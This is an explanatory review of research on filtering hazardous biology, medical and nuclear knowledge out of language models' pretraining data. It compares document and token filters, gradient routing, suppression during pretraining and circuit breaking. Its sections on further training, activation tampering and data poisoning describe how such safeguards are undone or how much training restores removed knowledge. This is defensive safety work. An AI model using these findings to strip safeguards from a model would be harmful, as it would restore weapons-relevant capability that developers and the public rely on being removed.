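The Strong Filter lowered accuracy on the full biology test from 52.79% to 39.91%. This drop removed 46% of the margin above chance, compared with 33% on WMDP in Anthropic's experiment. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the figures don't show which team had the better filter.

The ranking of the four filters is much less certain than their common effect. The error from the choice of questions is about 1.6 points per model on the robust set and 1.3 on the cloze set. O'Brien and colleagues also trained only one model per design, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between training runs. The Weak Filter has the best result of the four on the robust set and the worst on the cloze set, as one would expect if the differences were mostly noise.

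The four designs cover every combination of one or two stages in each phase, so averaging over pairs of models gives a steadier estimate of what ModernBERT contributes. These are the average changes, in percentage points, from adding it to the list:

| ModernBERT added to | Robust set | Cloze set | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing data | −1.4 | +1.4 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Web text | +1.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

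In the annealing phase, the second stage raises MMLU by 1.2 points, about three times the error from the choice of questions. It raises one biology score and lowers the other, each by about as much as the test's error, so there is no clear sign that it lets the model learn more of the knowledge the filter is meant to remove. On the web text, it makes no measurable difference to any of the scores.

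The rise in the general average is weak evidence of improvement, because most of it comes from LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The Weak Filter model scored 54% and the unfiltered model 47%, but removing biology papers is unlikely to make a model better at finishing stories. O'Brien and colleagues give the unfiltered model 52% in another table, so the score seems to depend on details of the testing. Without LAMBADA, the averages of all five models lie within one point of each other.

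The second stage is worth the compute in the annealing phase. Preparing ModernBERT and running it there took 0.61% of the training compute, and 0.6% more training would probably have raised the MMLU score by less than a point. The replacement documents may account for some of the benefit. Extending the second stage to the web text took only another 0.22%, but the test results don't support doing so.

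Using the list alone may still have a drawback that these tests don't measure. It removes about 30 million harmless web documents, many of them on biology and medicine, and it lowered MMLU by 1.7 points. If the whole loss fell on the four subjects closest to the filter's target (virology, medical genetics, and school and college biology), each would drop by about 24 points. O'Brien and colleagues claim no apparent loss, but only for abilities outside biology. A developer who wants a model that is useful to doctors should test it on medicine before choosing the list alone.

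A looser threshold for ModernBERT would filter out even less biology text. O'Brien and colleagues say their paper leaves out the results for their model with a threshold of 0.5, so a developer can't tell from it whether such a light filter would be enough.

### Further training on the target subject

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method for finished models, to see how well filtering survives further training. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the network that scramble its internal activations on hazardous text and preserve them on harmless text. Without further modification to the models, the two safeguards worked about equally well, with circuit breaking giving lower scores on the robust set and filtering on the cloze set.

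When the researchers trained the models further on the target subject, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as existing post-training safeguards withstand. Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, also wore off quickly when the researchers trained the models on harmless text about other subjects, while the filtered models' scores on the biology tests didn't change. Companies routinely train open-weight models on their own documents, so they could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to.

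Filtering did worse than circuit breaking in one of the tampering tests, which interfered with the models' internal activations instead of training them. In that test, filtering failed only on multiple-choice questions and held up on the cloze set, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had become better at using clues, not at biology. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, they add another round of further training on a different collection of text and report that the filtered model again resisted it.

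In a University of Oxford news release, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Filtered models' scores can rise with further training, though they were still well below the unfiltered model's when the experiment ended. The experiment does not show how much more training would close the gap.

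O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much, about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data, and that anyone able to run a short training job could run a longer one for little extra money. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than the computing time, and note that WMDP and its collections of papers cost over $200,000 to make. But this figure includes paying experts to write exam questions, so it only loosely indicates what the text cost. They also say it is poorly understood how the effort put into such a collection relates to its effect on a model. Their result is therefore best read as a comparison between safeguards, in which filtering was clearly the more durable. Pretraining may be able to do more than filtering alone achieved. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found medical knowledge much harder to regain when they actively suppressed it during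 pretraining as well as filtering it out.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by teaching the model false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with errors throughout, then mixed them into the annealing data. The models then relearned the subject slightly more slowly on the multiple-choice test, but their scores on other tests often rose. If the rewriting worked as intended, the false papers can't have taught the models correct facts. The researchers suggest that the papers familiarised the models with the language of biology, which helped them exploit clues in the answers. If so, modest gains on WMDP after any training on biology, including the further training described above, may partly reflect the same effect.

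### Information in the prompt

Filtering removes information from a model's training data, but the model can still get it from a document that a user puts in the prompt or that it fetches with a search tool. To test how models use such documents, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP's target papers. Each model answered the questions twice, once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt.

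With the abstract available, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at answering, even though the answer was in the text. The two safeguards therefore complement each other, since filtering keeps the knowledge out of the model and circuit breaking hinders the model from using it when the text supplies it. No model, even with both safeguards, resisted further training combined with access to the abstract.

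It is unclear how hard the open-book questions are. O'Brien and colleagues say they wanted questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial, but in the prompt they printed, they ask Claude for challenging, PhD-level questions that require solid background knowledge. In either case, the source text had to contain the answer. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would need the model to interpret long technical papers, notice what they leave out and combine them correctly, all of which requires background knowledge. A filtered model might be much worse at this than an unfiltered one, or general scientific knowledge might be enough. We can't tell from these questions, because none of them requires a model to work through more than one abstract.

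O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model can find hazardous text through a search tool, its user could usually search for the text directly, so the model contributes less. This argument is reasonable for finding information but less so for explaining it. They also suggest that a company that keeps its models on its own servers could filter its training data, then connect the model to a database of dual-use papers for approved researchers only. The company would then avoid training a second, unrestricted model, provided that the filtered model can make good use of the papers.

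### The objection from toxic text

Other researchers have found that removing bad data can make a model harder to align, or train to behave as its developer intends. Maini and co-authors (2025) and Li and co-authors (2025, a different Li from the one behind WMDP) filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data, then gave their models safety training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both teams found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than unfiltered models with safety training. Both suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to some extent before it can learn to avoid it.

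If the same were true of weapons knowledge, a CBRN filter could make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests less reliably, because the model would have learned little about what makes them dangerous.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that toxicity is a propensity, a tendency to respond in a certain way, and requires no precise knowledge. A model can produce an insult from ordinary words and a general sense of how people argue, both of which it can learn however the data is filtered. Scientific facts, by contrast, are exact and appear in only a small share of documents. A model that was never trained on a particular measurement can't produce it by changing its tone. On this view, filtering should work for facts that a model can learn only from specific documents, but should do little to change how polite or compliant the model is.

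Deep Ignorance tested part of this argument on two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from Maini and co-authors, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful further training and was substantially more vulnerable to one type of hostile prompt. Circuit breaking protected both models well. These results fit the claim that filtering does little against a propensity, though the researchers caution that the models are small and that larger ones may behave differently.

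The evidence that filtering does work for knowledge comes from other models, in the Deep Ignorance results and a study by Lee and co-authors (2025), who reached similar conclusions with models of up to 500 million parameters. The experiments on toxicity and on biology differ in model size, filters, type of training and measure of success, any of which could contribute to the opposite results. The measure of propensity could also reflect knowledge, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the answers to harmful requests both on whether the model tried to comply and on how well it succeeded. A fairer test would filter each kind of text separately from the same corpus, then give the resulting models the same training and subject them to the same attacks.

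Even if the distinction is right, it doesn't fully answer the objection. The toxicity studies concern models with safety training, and the Deep Ignorance models had none, so their scores can't show whether a filtered model learns to refuse hazardous requests as reliably as an unfiltered one. Poor refusals would matter little while the model lacks accurate information to give, but much more once a user supplies the missing papers in the prompt, because the model could then use information it might not recognise as dangerous.

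## Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents

A filter that scores whole documents has to keep or remove each one in full. Suppose a developer wants a model with no medical knowledge, and the corpus includes a travel memoir of 10,000 tokens. One paragraph of 150 tokens describes how doctors treated the writer's infection. Keeping the memoir leaves that paragraph in the corpus, while removing it also loses 9,850 harmless tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' filter would remove the whole memoir, because it removes a document if any chunk scores too high. Removing only the paragraph would lose much less harmless text, and developers can make even finer cuts, down to single tokens.

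Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested filtering single tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that Radford helped develop, as one reason to expect short passages to matter. It learned some French even though its training documents were in English, apparently from the occasional French quotation inside them.

Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Their definition of medicine covers what would be useful in a clinic, including symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not public health, psychiatry or pregnancy. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection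 of educational web pages. When trained on ordinary web pages, even the 1.8-billion-parameter models learned too little medicine for a filter to make a measurable difference.

Mixed documents were common in this collection. The token classifier found no medical tokens in about 23% of the documents, while 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% had a few medical tokens each, some of which were probably classification errors. A separate document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing the flagged documents would therefore discard one non-medical token for every medical one and still leave the medical passages in the other 82%.

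### Labelling a sample of tokens

Training a token classifier requires labelled tokens, which are harder to obtain than labelled documents because marking millions of words by hand is tedious and it is often unclear whether a word like "insert" is medical. Rathi and Radford derived their labels from the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.

At each token, a layer of such a model produces a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as references to health or research on one drug. Rathi and Radford used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4, a later and larger model, judged which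 descriptions were medical. Rathi and Radford discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600 medical ones.

A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are active on it at four or more standard deviations above their mean. The label then spreads to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature is active at all, and this repeats until no more tokens are labelled. The following example uses two features and invented activations, scaled so that the threshold is 4.

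| Token | Medical devices | Clinical procedures | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0 | 2.1 | not medical |
| will | 0 | 0 | not medical |
| insert | 0 | 3.0 | medical, in the second round of spreading |
| the | 0.4 | 0 | medical, in the first round |
| catheter | 6.2 | 5.1 | medical at once |
| today | 0 | 0 | not medical |

The spreading step marks the whole phrase "insert the catheter", which carries the knowledge, whereas a keyword list would match only "catheter". It also leaves errors, such as "nurse", which stays unlabelled here because "will" separates it from the phrase. Rathi and Radford chose the thresholds mostly by looking at the results, and they describe the labels as systematically noisy.

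### Training the token classifier

Rathi and Radford used a model of 9 billion parameters to label only a sample of the corpus, because running it over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute. The sample came from 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. They trained their classifiers on 8.2 million of its tokens, half of them medical.

The classifier needs to take account of the words on both sides of a token. "The virus spread" could come from a hospital report or a story about computer security, and the next few words usually settle which. Ordinary language models process text from left to right, so their internal state at "virus" reflects only what came before. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small models, one that predicts text from left to right and one from right to left, and joined their internal states at each token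 into one vector. On top of this they fitted a linear probe, which gives each number in the vector a weight:

P(medical) = σ(w · [h₁, h₂] + b).

Here h₁ and h₂ are the states of the two models, w contains the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Only w and b change during this last step. A probe this simple is less able to memorise errors in the labels than a fully fine-tuned model.

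| Model under the probe | Parameters | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 0.812 |
| RoBERTa-style model, trained on FineWeb-Edu | 65 million | 0.834 |
| Two-directional pair | 2 × 61 million | 0.880 |
| The same, with half its training text from PubMed | 2 × 61 million | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | 2 × 113 million | 0.885 |
| Final pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.894 |

PubMed is a large index of medical papers, and RoBERTa is a variant of BERT. Switching to the two-directional pair produced the biggest gain. Medical training text helped slightly on the validation documents but not on the test documents, which came only from the web. ModernBERT, which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned as a document filter, did worst in this comparison. However, Rathi and Radford only fitted a probe and left the model's parameters unchanged, so it might have done better with full fine-tuning.

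The document classifier, a probe on the same final pair, reached a test F1 of 0.941, compared with 0.894 for the token classifier. These scores don't show which one finds medical text more accurately, because Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the document labels and Gemma's features the token labels. The scores also count different units. A document classifier gets full credit for flagging a medical article even if half of the article is harmless. If half of the tokens in the flagged documents are medical, a document filter has a token-level precision of 50%, and its token-level F1 can't exceed 0.67 even with perfect recall.

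Rathi and Radford say that running such a classifier takes a small fraction of pretraining compute. This is true for large models but less so for their 1.8-billion-parameter model. The final pair of classifier models has about 448 million parameters combined. By the estimate p/(3P), where p is the classifier's parameter count and P is that of the model being trained, running the pair over the corpus takes about 8% of the compute needed to train the 1.8-billion model. Pretraining the pair took roughly another 12%. For a model with 70 billion parameters, running the pair would take 0.2% of the training compute, and the share for pretraining it would be negligible.

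### Two ways to filter a token

A developer can't simply delete flagged words, because the sentences around them would stop making sense. The milder alternative is loss masking, in which the model still processes the flagged token but training ignores how well the model predicted it. The training loss on a text becomes

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others. The model never practises predicting medical words. However, they remain in the context for the next harmless words, so the model can still learn something about how people use them. If "catheter" often comes shortly before "hospital bed", for instance, knowing this helps to predict "bed".

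The stricter method, which Rathi and Radford call removal, also replaces each flagged token with a blank. The model then gets no information from the medical words themselves, though the blanks still show where tokens are missing. However, harmless text next to a blank becomes harder to learn from.

### What the models learned

To compare token and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford varied each method's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each version of the corpus. They measured loss on medical and biology papers. For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering raised biology loss less than document filtering did. This advantage held across the range and is the paper's best evidence for filtering tokens.

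The most striking figure comes from the largest models. Rathi and Radford trained a series of unfiltered models and plotted their medical loss against their training compute. For each filtered model, they then found how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss:

slowdown = compute of the filtered model / compute of the equally good unfiltered model.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size. Dividing the filtered model's size by the square root of the slowdown therefore gives the size of an unfiltered model that performs equally well. After document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and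 after token removal, about as well as one of 22 million.

The 7,000-fold slowdown from token filtering is less exact than the 30-fold slowdown from document filtering. The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters and used about 1/890 of the largest model's compute. Unless Rathi and Radford also trained a smaller unfiltered model, they must have extrapolated the baseline curve below its smallest model to get 7,000. They also chose each classifier's threshold to maximize F1, not to equalize the harm to biology, so some of the gap between the two figures may reflect a more aggressive token filter.

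Loss on medical text also overstates how well token filtering removes medical knowledge. A model that never has to predict medical words learns to give them very low probabilities, which raises its loss whether or not it has learned any medicine from the context. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss is biased towards masking, and they also tested the largest models on questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Scores on other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

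Claude Sonnet 4 also graded free-form answers to health questions that people commonly search for. The token-filtered models answered correctly far less often than the unfiltered model. The paper gives the factor as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a model trained with token removal said that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. It had evidently learned the temperature sense of "cold" from text that the filter didn't remove.

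The advantage over document filtering is smaller when measured by further training. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until their medical loss matched the unfiltered model's. Undoing token removal took about nine times as much text as undoing document filtering, and undoing loss masking took about twice as much. A ninefold advantage is still large, but it is well below the ratio of 7,000 to 30.

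### Larger models

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, and a second group has since found a similar trend. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for the removable-module method that Anthropic developed with AE Studio. They confirm that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size on the filtered subjects, which the earlier summary of that work only implied. The gap stayed small on other subjects.

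In Rathi and Radford's experiments, medical loss fell as the filtered models grew, but more slowly than for unfiltered models, so the gap widened even though the larger filtered models improved. A large enough filtered model could therefore reach any given level of medical knowledge, though it would need much more compute. For a developer worried about an absolute level of hazardous knowledge, the extra compute matters less than whether the planned model is large enough to reach that level.

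The trend also may not continue in larger models. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research on data poisoning, the planting of malicious text in a corpus, which found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous documents that a filter misses, a larger corpus with the same miss rate would contain more than enough to influence a model. Rathi and Radford also think very capable models might learn from the few examples that get through. No experiment so far has used a model with more than 7 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models have.

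Filtering became about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began masking only after 40% of training. A developer who filters only the last stage of pretraining to save compute would therefore lose most of the benefit.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

The objection from toxic text is that a model must know harmful material to refuse requests for it. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

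The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but it didn't refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did badly because it refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, apparently having learned to refuse in general.

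Their explanation is that a model can distinguish words it was trained to predict from words it was not. Refusing all medical questions requires only this distinction. Judging toxicity is harder because toxic sentences consist mostly of familiar words. In a further test that fits this explanation, small classifiers fitted to the models' internal states could tell medical from other text almost as well after token filtering as before. They were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed equally.

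So a developer could probably train a filtered model to refuse a whole hazardous field, but not to answer some questions within it and refuse others. The poor result for document filtering is less certain. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a written sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary questions and came close to the unfiltered one on health questions. They did not test disguised requests or requests with medical papers attached, both of which would be harder.

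### How much wrong labels matter

No CBRN classifier will have perfect labels, so it is useful to know how quickly filtering fails as errors accumulate. Rathi and Radford took the output of their best classifier, which already disagreed with Gemma's labels on 11% of tokens, and flipped a random share of its decisions. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the share flipped is r, the new error rate is

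1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

Flipping 5% of the classifier's decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 15%. The first few errors did the most damage, and later ones did progressively less.

This pattern is expected if a model learns most from the first examples it sees of a subject. A model with 521 million parameters trains on about 10 billion tokens. If a tenth of them are medical and the filter catches nearly all of those, flipping 5% of its decisions puts back about 50 million medical tokens. These are the model's first real exposure to medicine, so they would teach it more than another 50 million would.

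Random errors may be a harsher test than a real classifier's mistakes, because they let through a little of every medical subject. A real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text, such as new terminology or plain-language explanations. The model would then learn those parts well and others hardly at all. For weapons knowledge, that could be better or worse than random errors, depending on which parts the classifier missed.

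Lowering the threshold can compensate for some errors. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion medical tokens and 90 billion others. At one threshold, a filter removes 85% of the medical tokens and 2% of the others, which leaves 1.5 billion medical tokens and 88 billion others. At a much lower threshold, it removes 99% of the medical tokens and 40% of the others, which leaves 0.1 billion and 54 billion. The lower threshold cuts the remaining medical text by a factor of 15 but the other text by a factor of less than two. A large model may still learn what it needs from the remaining other text.

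In Rathi and Radford's experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, lower thresholds brought the larger models closer to the combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, but also lowered performance on everything. They conclude that even bad classifiers can become effective filters with enough compute, but they varied the threshold only for their best classifier. A poor classifier's performance would depend on whether it ranks most hazardous tokens above most harmless ones, and no threshold can fix a ranking that places an entire hazardous topic near the bottom.

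Rathi and Radford set each of their token classifiers to remove exactly 20% of tokens, and the better classifiers made better filters. At Anthropic, however, the judge with the highest F1 on synthetic documents added nothing to the filter. The results probably differ partly because Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on pages from the corpus they were going to filter.

### Training on rough labels

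For some hazardous subjects, no available model may have features precise enough to label single tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore tried having Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences, then giving every token the label of its document or sentence. Token classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse, and models trained on text filtered by these classifiers were only slightly further from the ideal, although the difference grew with model size.

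A probe can learn to classify single tokens from document labels, even though a medical article's label also marks words like "the" and "Tuesday" as medical. Those words are about as common in other articles, so they don't help the probe separate the two groups. "Catheter" appears almost entirely in medical articles, so it gets a high weight. Over millions of tokens, many of the labeling errors cancel out.

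Token classifiers were also more accurate than the weaker classifier that had labelled their training data. Rathi and Radford trained a probe on a pair of models with 13 million parameters each, used it to label new text, and trained a probe on the 224-million-parameter pair with those labels. When they repeated the procedure with whole documents, the larger classifier was less accurate than the smaller one. They don't say why, but part of the reason may be that the sample has far fewer documents than tokens, leaving fewer examples over which mistakes can average out. Half of the sample contains about 4 million tokens but only 64,000 documents.

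This result is encouraging for CBRN filters because expert labels are scarce. It suggests that specialists could label a modest number of documents and a token classifier could learn the finer distinctions itself. However, rough labels might work less well for hazardous biology, which doesn't have a large vocabulary of its own as medicine does.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method meant to work even when the classifier misses some hazardous text. It keeps the hazardous text in the corpus but controls which parameters change in response to it. Gradients determine how the training program adjusts each parameter after an example. For text labelled as hazardous, the program blocks or weakens the gradients outside a reserved part of the network, so that the knowledge collects in the reserved part, which the developer deletes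 after training.

Gradient routing can cope with missing labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved part of the network has learned to predict text on the target subject, it also helps predict unlabelled text on that subject. The rest of the network then has less to learn from such text. In a test on children's stories, the aim was to remove stories about forests. When some of those stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but did more harm to the model's performance on other stories.

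Cloud and colleagues then trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 common words from virology. Deleting the reserved part badly damaged the whole model, so they repaired it with a short period of ordinary training. After that repair and a brief retraining on two papers from the WMDP collection, loss on the WMDP papers was 0.18 higher than before deletion, and loss on general text was 0.03 higher. Most of the difference remained when they left the 20 words out of the measurement, so the method had affected more of virology than those words.

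*Beyond Data Filtering*, by Shilov and colleagues, refines the method. Text confidently labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved part of the network. That part is switched off for some of the harmless text, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Uncertain text trains the whole model as usual. To measure how much knowledge ends up outside the reserved part, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on under 1 million Spanish tokens. A filter with the same misses would have left all 144 million in the training data. The share of Spanish knowledge that leaked out of the reserved part also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

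These models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology. In the harder test, on biology from Wikipedia with a 254-million-parameter model, the method still did better than filtering but made training about 5% to 6% less efficient. Roland and colleagues report a similar advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete, at 800 million parameters and on subjects that included virology. None of the three papers reports WMDP results, and the largest models trained with incomplete labels are much smaller than the Deep Ignorance models.

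### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi go a step further with the text that a filter removes, and use it to train the model to predict medicine badly. Their method, DETER, begins with document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step on strongly medical documents in the opposite direction from normal training, which raises the model's loss on them. In simplified form, an ordinary step and a suppression step are

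θ ← θ − η∇L(harmless text) and θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text),

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the size of an ordinary step and c for the strength of suppression, usually 5 and 3 for the largest model. The extra steps add about 2% to the training compute. Ordinary training continues between them and repairs most of the damage to other subjects.

To measure tamper resistance, Glarou and Jaggi trained each finished model on PubMed papers until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took. For unlearning, they took a model trained on document-filtered data and applied the method Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP.

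| Model size | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering and unlearning | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing suppression took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone, and this ratio grew with model size. Undoing token removal took only a little over twice as much text as undoing document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford found a ninefold difference. Rathi and Radford used larger models, and the two teams used different classifiers and training methods, so it is hard to say which ratio is more typical.

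At the largest size, token removal harmed biology more than document filtering did, although both filters removed 20% of the tokens. Document filtering raised the loss on correct answers by 1.27 for medical questions and 0.44 for biology questions, while token removal raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. The two rises were larger by about the same proportion. This does not contradict the comparison by Rathi and Radford, because a document filter strict enough to match the token filter on medicine might have harmed biology even more. But a developer who switches from filtering documents to removing tokens, and removes the same amount of text, shouldn't expect to spare biology. Suppression was more selective, with rises of 4.09 for medicine and 0.59 for biology.

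All the amounts in the table are small. At about 2,000 tokens per training passage, 0.10 million tokens is about 50 passages, too few to cover much of medicine. The model probably learned to predict the style and common vocabulary of medical papers, which is enough to lower its loss. Glarou and Jaggi tested the 521-million-parameter models on medical questions when they met the target. The document-filtered model's loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the additional training and 1.54 above it afterward. The additional training had undone the filter by the paper's definition, but the model had regained none of the medical knowledge those questions measure.

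The figures therefore cannot be compared with those for WMDP. The three experiments below all trained a document-filtered model on the subject that had been filtered out, but the recovery target differed in each.

| Experiment | Model size | Subject removed | Goal of the further training | Tokens on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | medicine | the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | 0.10 million |
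| *Beyond Data Filtering*, weaker filter | 254 million | biology in Wikipedia | the unfiltered model's loss on Wikipedia's biology articles | 85 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | hazardous biology | the unfiltered model's accuracy on WMDP questions | not reached after about 300 million |

In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of article used in the test. It had learned from about 137 million tokens of biology, so a filtered model needed a comparable amount to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a model trained directly on medical papers could match its loss on such papers more easily. Familiarity with the style of a paper helps much less on WMDP, which requires the model to choose correct facts. The models also differ in size and in how much text they had trained on.

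The comparison between methods within the DETER experiment is more reliable, but it also depends on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued training the two largest models, up to about 16 million tokens for the 1.03-billion-parameter model, the models with suppression kept their advantage over document filtering on medical questions but lost their advantage over token removal. They suggest combining suppression with token filtering as a next step. A developer who tries this would need a precise classifier, because each mistaken flag would train the model to predict harmless text badly.

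## Nuclear, chemical and protein-sequence data

The text experiments used labels from collections of English papers or from a language model's judgement. Neither source suits all CBRN material. Much knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so the people best able to label it may not be able to explain their labels. A chemical's danger depends on its structure, which a text can express in many ways or leave out. Gene and protein databases, by contrast, record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove viral sequences by category without a text classifier.

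### A nuclear classifier built without classified knowledge

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear subjects. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The classifier screens conversations with the chatbot Claude, not pretraining data, but filtering nuclear text from pretraining data would also require help from experts who can't disclose everything they know.

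NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then compiled a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier. Anthropic has not published the indicators or said what kind of classifier it built.

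An indicator can help protect a secret without containing it. For example, a central bank could ask shopkeepers to report customers who want to know how tills recognise forged banknotes, without telling the shopkeepers how the tills do it.

Testing the classifier was also difficult because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, nor NNSA its classified material. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the classifier on them, and NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

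The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. Since every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, the share of harmful prompts, h, must satisfy

0.052 × h = 0.038,

which gives 73%. With 300 prompts, that would be about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 harmless ones.

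Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would have about a 5% chance of classifying all 81 correctly. On a corpus with a million harmless documents on nuclear subjects and 1,000 hazardous ones, only 2.6% of the documents it flagged would be hazardous. Ruling out a false-alarm rate above 0.1% with similar confidence would take about 3,000 harmless examples with no errors.

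The test was probably also easier than real use. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Anthropic's own post mentions only testing, but repeatedly refining the classifier against the same prompts would inflate its score too. In real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East, which Anthropic recognised as harmless only after a second system had summarised several flagged conversations together. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real traffic and caught prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running, but it gives no error rates for this traffic.

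### What would change for a nuclear corpus

A filter for pretraining data would need different indicators, because a document such as a physics textbook doesn't contain a request that reveals something about a person's purpose, as a chatbot conversation does. News would also be a bigger problem, because a web crawl contains decades of the kind of reporting on nuclear weapons that caused the false alarms. Reviewing documents from the same website together might supply some of the context that the summaries gave, but a developer would have to test this.

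Mistakes in a pretraining filter would also be harder to correct. Anthropic can update a classifier that monitors conversations whenever it finds a fault, but the model is trained on whatever a pretraining filter misses, and correcting that properly requires another training run.

Labels would be easier to check because public web pages raise fewer privacy concerns than chats, so NNSA could review real documents. But its labels on real documents might reveal more than labels on artificial prompts. If two published accounts contradict each other and the agency marks only one as hazardous, that could suggest to readers that the marked account is accurate. A label on an artificial prompt mainly reveals that a subject is sensitive, which the indicators already reveal. The agency could reduce the risk by running the developer's filter on its own computers and reporting only the overall error rates,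 so that the developer wouldn't learn which documents the filter got wrong.

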